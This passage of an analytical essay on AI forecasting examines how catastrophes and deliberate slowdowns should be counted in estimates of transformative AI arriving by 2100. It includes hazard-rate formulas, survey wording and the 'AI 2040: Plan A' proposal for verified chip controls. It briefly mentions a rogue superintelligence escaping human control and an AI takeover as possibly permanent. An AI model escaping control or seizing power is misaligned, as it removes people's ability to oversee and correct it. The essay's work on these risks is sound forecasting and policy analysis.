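The disasters overlap, since a great war could easily cause a depression. If they overlapped completely, pandemics and depressions would derail AGI only when a war would have done so anyway. The chance of avoiding all three would then be 70 percent instead of 60, and the final result would still be less than 0.5 percent.

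Dependence among the technical steps matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give equal weight to seven levels of demand for chips, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. But this step comes after AGI has become cheap to run, and cheap AGI probably needs less hardware. If only the three lowest levels remained possible, the chance of making enough chips and electricity would be about 94 percent instead of 46, which would double the final result. Better AI researchers could also improve algorithms, learning, costs and robots together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest handling closely linked steps by keeping the least likely one and setting the rest to 100 percent. Doing this for all five technical steps leaves only the 16 percent for cost and raises the final result to 6 percent, which is 15 times their estimate but still low.

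So the argument depends heavily on the 16 percent, which now looks much too pessimistic. It relies on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. Nobody knows whether AGI needs to match the brain's computation, but AI is already useful. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research paper with less than $1,500 of AI credit each, plus the cost of experiments. At $25 an hour, $1,500 would buy 60 hours of human work, probably less than a person would need to do the same engineering.

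Progress on the other technical steps has been uneven. AI's success in mathematics and programming makes the 60 percent estimate for algorithms look low, and large-scale reinforcement learning has given AI a fast way to learn tasks that a computer can score. Robots are still clumsy, so the 60 percent estimate for them may have been about right. Chip production has grown very quickly, but electricity supply and local opposition to data centres could still limit it.

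As the technical steps become more likely, derailments account for more of the remaining doubt. If each technical step were 90 percent likely, for example, the chance of completing them all would be 59 percent, and derailments would cut it to 22 percent. That cut would be too large for someone who expects AGI soon, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI would probably arrive in the last five years before the deadline, when even a short delay could make it miss. They advise people who expect AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower derailment risks. A war that delayed AGI from 2031 to 2036 would not count as a derailment by their definition.

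### A race between arrival and interruption

Simple mathematics can show how much the expected date matters. Suppose that transformative AI arrives at a constant rate λ, and that a catastrophe ends AI development for the rest of the century at a constant hazard rate *h*. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−(λ+*h*)*t*). Multiplying this by λ gives the rate at which AI arrives at that moment without a catastrophe having come first. Adding up all the moments from now until year *T* gives

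P(arrival within *T* years) = λ/(λ + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(λ+*h*)*T*)).

The fraction λ/(λ + *h*) is the probability that AI arrives before a catastrophe if there is no deadline, and the rest of the formula accounts for the deadline. If the median arrival time without catastrophes is *m* years, then λ = 0.693/*m*. The table uses *T* = 74 years, the time left until 2100.

| Median arrival without catastrophes | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1% a year | *h* = 0.3% a year | *h* = 0.5% a year |
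|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 20 years | 92% | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| 50 years | 64% | 62% | 59% | 55% |

If the median arrival time is five years, AI takes about seven years to arrive on average, and a catastrophe risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to only 3 or 4 percent over that time. If the median is 50 years, the same annual risk takes nine percentage points off the chance that AI arrives by 2100. The deadline still lowers that chance more than catastrophes do, because AI fails to arrive by 2100 in 36 percent of cases even when *h* is zero.

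Choosing a realistic *h* requires converting a probability by 2100 into a yearly one. Globaia does this by solving 1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)^75, where *P* is the probability by 2100 and *p* the probability per year. The superforecasters' 9 percent chance of a catastrophe becomes about 0.13 percent a year, and the experts' 20 percent becomes about 0.3 percent. The last column's hazard of 0.5 percent a year gives a 31 percent chance by 2100, which is more pessimistic than the median of either group. That column also rests on the pessimistic assumption that nobody could resume AI development before 2100 after a catastrophe.

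For the same reason, the 3 percent yearly risk of a war over Taiwan does not belong in the formula. Such a war would delay AI by a few years, so it makes more sense to subtract the delay from *T*. A five-year delay lowers the chance for a 50-year median from 64 to 62 percent and makes almost no difference for a five-year median.

Real hazards won't be constant. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that rivals may attack as AGI gets close, the danger will be greatest just before arrival. If a fast race raised *h* to 2 percent a year, the chance that AI arrives first would fall to 87 percent for a five-year median, well below any figure in the table's first row. The constant arrival rate is also too simple, because it implies that AI will certainly arrive eventually, whereas some forecasters think it may never be able to do everything people can.

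### Whether AI could still arrive after a collapse

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a war, pandemic or depression could stop work on AGI for decades without preventing its arrival by 2100. They think a disaster would prevent that only if it left people permanently unable to build AGI or no longer interested in it. They therefore put the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 70 percent for AGI by 2043 and 90 percent for AGI by 2100, even though the later date leaves much more time for wars.

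A disaster might hinder AI development more by destroying key chip suppliers than by reducing the population. If it killed 10 percent of humanity, about 7.4 billion people would remain, roughly as many as in 2015, when AI research was already advancing quickly. But the deaths and damage would be uneven. Specialists at single locations make some of the tools and optical parts that chip factories need. A nuclear war could destroy several of these places at once, and the survivors would need food, power and transport before they needed better chips.

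The Great Depression gives some idea of how long recovery can take. American patent applications fell by more than 40 percent and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, even though the factories and universities were still there. People kept inventing throughout the 1930s, however, so invention probably suffered less than patent applications did. A collapse would destroy far more, but the survivors would know what AI can do and might still have the research papers and some of the trained models. Those would save them from repeating much of the work, as long as they had chips to run the models.

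The same arithmetic can be applied to a collapse that happens now, assuming that AI development later resumes from where it stopped. After a 20-year recovery, the chance of arrival by 2100 would still be almost 100 percent with a five-year median, and 53 percent with a 50-year median. After a 40-year recovery, the figures would be 99 and 38 percent. The five-year case is too optimistic, because companies could not instantly return to today's spending, but only a very slow recovery would use up the whole century.

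If recovery takes 40 years, a collapse after 2060 would leave no time to develop AI before 2100. With a constant yearly risk, slightly more than half of this century's collapses would come after 2060. Those later collapses would matter little to someone who expects AI in the 2030s, because it would probably have arrived already. For someone who expects AI in the 2080s, even a collapse followed by a full recovery could delay it into the next century.

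## When catastrophes can be left out of a scenario

A scenario that describes how AI development might go can reasonably leave out catastrophes. An estimate of whether AI will arrive by 2100 needs to account for them, either from the start or in a later adjustment. A scenario used to choose a policy can leave them out if none of the options would change how likely or how damaging a catastrophe would be.

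### Why writers leave them out

The most practical reason to leave out catastrophes is that nobody can examine every combination of events. CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It considered adding two more, whether there would be a global economic crisis and whether China would cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, which would have raised the number to 2,048. CFG dropped both because it saw them mainly as influences on things it was already tracking, such as whether AI can automate AI research. It still included an invasion of Taiwan in one of its endings, where the war slows the growth of computing power.

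A scenario without catastrophes also gives people a baseline. To estimate how much a war over Taiwan would set AI back, people first need an account of what companies would have built without the war.

Many decisions matter only if AI development continues. Suppose a government is choosing between two ways of taxing AI companies, and a nuclear war would make both worthless. The chance of war lowers the expected value of both taxes by the same proportion, so it can't change which one is better, though it could still affect whether either is worth its cost. For the same reason, catastrophes didn't affect the choice between retraining workers and verifying a pause in the earlier example, where both policies scored zero after a catastrophe.

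### The wording in AI surveys

AI surveys have included this assumption since at least 2011. That year, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom began their question about human-level AI with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", as Müller and Bostrom report. In their own survey, Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts has used the same words in its surveys of AI researchers.

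These clauses rule out different things. A depression that halved research budgets would be a major disruption to science, but it probably wouldn't be a global catastrophe that halts progress. A treaty banning advanced AI would certainly disrupt AI research, but a researcher who supported the treaty might not call the disruption negative. So some respondents may have assumed no deliberate slowdown, while others allowed for one.

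People who quote survey forecasts often drop the condition that science continues undisrupted. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that all its dates for high-level machine intelligence depend on this condition. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, begin their 2047 forecast with "If science continues undisrupted". But Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives their dates without the condition, and Sarma and colleagues omit it when they quote 2047 in their summary.

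Leaving out catastrophes hardly affects the 2047 date. At a catastrophe risk of 0.3 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the 24 years after the survey is about 7 percent. Even if every such catastrophe came before HLMI and prevented it, the chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall only from 50 percent to about 46 or 47 percent. The clause excluding catastrophes can therefore explain very little of the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour.

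Leaving out catastrophes matters more for 2100. The survey estimate for the chance of HLMI by then is just under 80 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, the overall chance of HLMI could be as low as 64 percent. The true reduction would be smaller, because some catastrophes would come after HLMI and people could recover from others.

Müller and Bostrom also left some doubters out of their averages. When they asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90 percent likely, 28 of their 170 respondents ticked "never". The median of 2075 excludes these 28, who thought HLMI would never become that likely even if nothing disrupted science.

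Adding a condition to a question may change people's answers as well as what the answers mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted AI Impacts' question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment by adding a parenthesis about AI being "unimpeded". Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The added condition is one likely reason for the gap. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so we can't tell from these results how much difference the condition made.

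### Baselines in other fields

Forecasters made similar assumptions long before AI surveys. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called their baseline "surprise-free", meaning that it wouldn't surprise someone who shared their view of current trends, not that they expected no surprises. They used the baseline to describe a "standard world", compared it with several variations, and gave nuclear war its own chapter.

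The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put more of its assumptions in writing. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and separately assumed no new policies to limit climate change. The second assumption was useful because it let governments see how emissions might grow if they did nothing. Reading those scenarios as a prediction that governments would do nothing would have been a serious mistake.

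The United Nations makes the assumption less visibly in *World Population Prospects*. Its main projection extends trends in births, deaths and migration. It accounts for past crises, such as COVID-19, but includes no future nuclear war. The UN also publishes ranges meant to have a 95 percent chance of containing the true population. It bases them largely on how birth and death rates have varied since 1950, a period without a global catastrophe on the scale that AI forecasters worry about. Although the ranges look like overall probabilities, they are of little use for estimating the population if such a catastrophe happens.

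These precedents show that leaving out catastrophes is a respectable practice, but it is easier to justify in population projections than in AI scenarios. A slightly higher birth rate in Nigeria barely changes the chance of a nuclear war, so a demographer can leave war out without distorting the rest of the projection. Rapid progress in AI, however, might raise the chance of war considerably.

### Catastrophes that AI helps to cause

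AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked 1,345 researchers about dangers over the next thirty years, and 73 percent felt substantial or extreme concern that AI would help dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, covers a loss of control to a rogue superintelligence and a global war caused by competition between AI superpowers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that many essential institutions could fail at once if they rely on the same AI models. None of these sources shows how likely such a catastrophe is. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probability and warn that evidence for one step towards a disaster isn't evidence for all of them.

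A war over Taiwan is an example of a catastrophe that could be closely linked to AI progress. CFG thought that if China invaded mainly to control chip production, it would probably do so as a last resort, because it feared falling behind in AI. Fast American progress would then help cause the war that interrupted that progress. CFG also expected such a war to make an AI arms race more likely, so the war might slow AI development while making governments more determined to pursue it.

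Disasters too small to stop AI development directly could still stop it by frightening people. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident leads governments to restrict development, and the growth of computing power slows sharply. A forecaster who puts accidents and deliberate restrictions in separate categories therefore still has to account for how an accident makes restrictions more likely.

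"Assume no catastrophe" can mean two things. Suppose countries race to build AI in 50 of 100 possible futures and develop it more slowly in the other 50. War stops AI development in 15 of the racing futures and five of the slower ones. One way to assume no catastrophe is to remove the futures with a war, which leaves 35 racing futures and 45 slower ones and lowers the chance of a race from 50 to 44 percent. War was still a danger in the remaining futures, but people were lucky enough to avoid it. The other way is to keep the chance of a race at 50 percent and assume there was never any danger of war, even in a race. Surveys don't usually make clear which one their respondents should imagine.

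### What goes missing with the bad futures

Leaving catastrophes out of a scenario makes good outcomes look more likely than they are. Suppose that in 15 of 100 possible futures, a nuclear war or pandemic comes before transformative AI. In another 60, AI arrives and things go well, and in the other 25, AI arrives and things go badly. If we leave out the first 15, things go well in 71 percent of the remaining futures, compared with 60 percent of all 100.

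Assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist can also make AI look more dangerous. AI Impacts asked researchers to make this assumption, and on average they gave a 9 percent chance that HLMI's long-run effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. If the chance that HLMI will ever exist is 80 percent, the overall chance of an extremely bad outcome from it is about 7 percent. Disasters may still happen in the 20 percent of futures without HLMI, but they would have other causes.

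A more practical problem is that leaving out catastrophes can make useful policies look wasteful. A vaccine stockpile is a waste of money in a scenario without pandemics, and so is a spare chip factory in Europe if chips from Taiwan always arrive on time. Sarma and colleagues argue for planning for early AGI on the grounds that governments should prepare for serious events even if they seem unlikely. That is an equally good reason for AI planners to include some catastrophes in their scenarios.

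### A slowdown is a choice

A deliberate slowdown would also delay AI, but it differs from a war or pandemic because companies or governments would choose it. A president deciding whether to seek a pause needs forecasts of what will happen with and without one. An estimate that the president has a 20 percent chance of seeking a pause would not help with that decision. But a company planning where to build data centres has little influence over the president, so it needs to know how likely a pause is.

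The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown in which companies pause together and governments then reach an international agreement, because companies are not on track to align an SAR and China could probably steal the method for training it. If people took this advice and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would be untested, because its assumption would not have held.

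*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, makes the opposite assumption. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains how the delay works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit, so each country can check that the other isn't secretly training a more dangerous AI. The monitoring technology for this would take a year or two to prepare. The governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the most brilliant humans. Those AIs then work on alignment, under heavy guard, before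 anyone builds superintelligence.

The delay lasts ten years instead of fifty largely because the deal might not survive for fifty. The New START arms control treaty between the United States and Russia broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips might also achieve its own intelligence explosion, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, small groups might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

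*AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests. It therefore helps show what a deal could look like if American leaders wanted one, but it isn't evidence that they will want one. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the obstacles as a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just taken an interest in AI safety, and tensions with China. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

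In this story, AI can do most white-collar jobs by the mid-2030s despite the slowdown, and the economy is growing by double- or even triple-digit percentages each year. A slowdown aimed at superintelligence can therefore delay the last stages of self-improvement while AI still transforms the world. Such a slowdown also has little effect on forecasts for 2100, since a delay from 2030 to 2040 leaves sixty years.

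As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to a pause, and the proposals remained recommendations. In August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives tentative ideas for American regulation. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

AI researchers may have become more willing to slow down. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent said the same of faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions and respondents differed, so this is only rough evidence of a change. The 2023 respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally,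 which removes one of the main objections to a slowdown, that rivals might carry on.

### Describing a path

A scenario that describes one possible path can leave out catastrophes unrelated to that path, but it should address those the path makes more likely. A story about an AI arms race can ignore asteroids and natural pandemics, but it should at least explain why the race doesn't end in war, especially since a few of the tabletop games based on *AI 2027* ended in a world war.

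The writer should also state which events the scenario excludes, for how long, and whether a slowdown is one of them. For example, the writer could say, "This scenario assumes that no war, pandemic or collapse stops AI development for more than a year before 2035, and that governments do not agree on a pause." A reader can then put a probability on that condition, which is much harder with "assuming no major disruption".

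### Estimating a probability by 2100

For a probability, the excluded futures have to go back in. The simplest method is to sort futures by what happens first. Let *N* be the futures in which AI arrives or the deadline passes before any interruption, *S* those in which a deliberate slowdown comes first, and *C* those in which a catastrophe comes first. The overall chance that AI arrives by the deadline is

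P(arrival) = P(arrival | *N*) × P(*N*) + P(arrival | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(arrival | *C*) × P(*C*).

The vertical bar means "given". The table applies this formula to SAR with invented numbers.

| What happens first | Share of futures, by 2030 | Chance of SAR by 2030 | Share of futures, by 2100 | Chance of SAR by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 73% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 25% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
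| Catastrophe | 2% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| All futures | 100% | 63% | 100% | 83% |

The chance of SAR by 2030 falls from 80 percent to 63 percent once the other futures are included. Slowdowns account for 15 points of the drop and catastrophes for less than two. The chance by 2100 falls from 90 percent to 83 percent, and catastrophes account for four of those points and slowdowns for three. If these numbers are right, leaving out catastrophes would make a forecast for the next few years only slightly too high, while leaving out slowdowns would make it much too high. Leaving out either would make a forecast for 2100 somewhat too high.

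The hazard rates in the previous section are only a starting point for P(*C*), because they come from forecasts about catastrophes in general. P(*C*) should be higher for someone who expects a dangerous race, and lower for someone who expects AI to arrive in a few years without one. The chance that AI arrives after a catastrophe shouldn't be zero by default, since people might recover in time.

A forecast that already accounts for catastrophes should also not be reduced for them again. The AI Impacts figure of just under 80 percent for HLMI by 2100 assumes no major disruption, so it needs to be reduced. The expert panel LEAP's 80 percent for AGI by 2100 already allows for catastrophes and slowdowns, so reducing it would understate the panel's estimate.

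### Choosing a policy

When comparing policies, a government can leave out a catastrophe only if none of the options changes its probability or its damage. A choice between two taxes on AI companies may meet this test, but a choice about how fast to build AI usually won't.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast national AI programme is worth ten points if there is no war and a slower one is worth nine. If the fast programme raises the chance of war from 5 to 20 percent, and a war would make either programme worthless, the fast programme's expected value is 8 points and the slower one's is 8.55. A government that left war out of the scenario would therefore choose the worse programme. It would make the same mistake if it used the same average chance of war for both programmes, because that ignores the difference in risk between them.

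Catastrophes can also be a reason not to develop AI slowly. Astral Codex Ten argues that a longer delay lowers the risk from AI by giving people more time to work on alignment, but leaves them exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-aligned AI might prevent. At some point, which the post puts decades rather than centuries away, the added danger outweighs the benefit.

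A rough calculation supports waiting for at least a few years. At 0.3 percent a year, a ten-year delay adds about a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe, assuming that aligned AI would have prevented all of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an equally bad AI disaster by more than three percentage points. A smaller reduction might be enough, because people could recover from many wars and pandemics, but an AI takeover might be permanent. The 0.3 percent also includes disasters caused by AI, so the risk from other causes is probably lower. A fifty-year delay would be much harder to justify, because at the same rate it would add about a 14 percent chance of a catastrophe. In a scenario that leaves catastrophes out, neither delay would appear to add any such risk.
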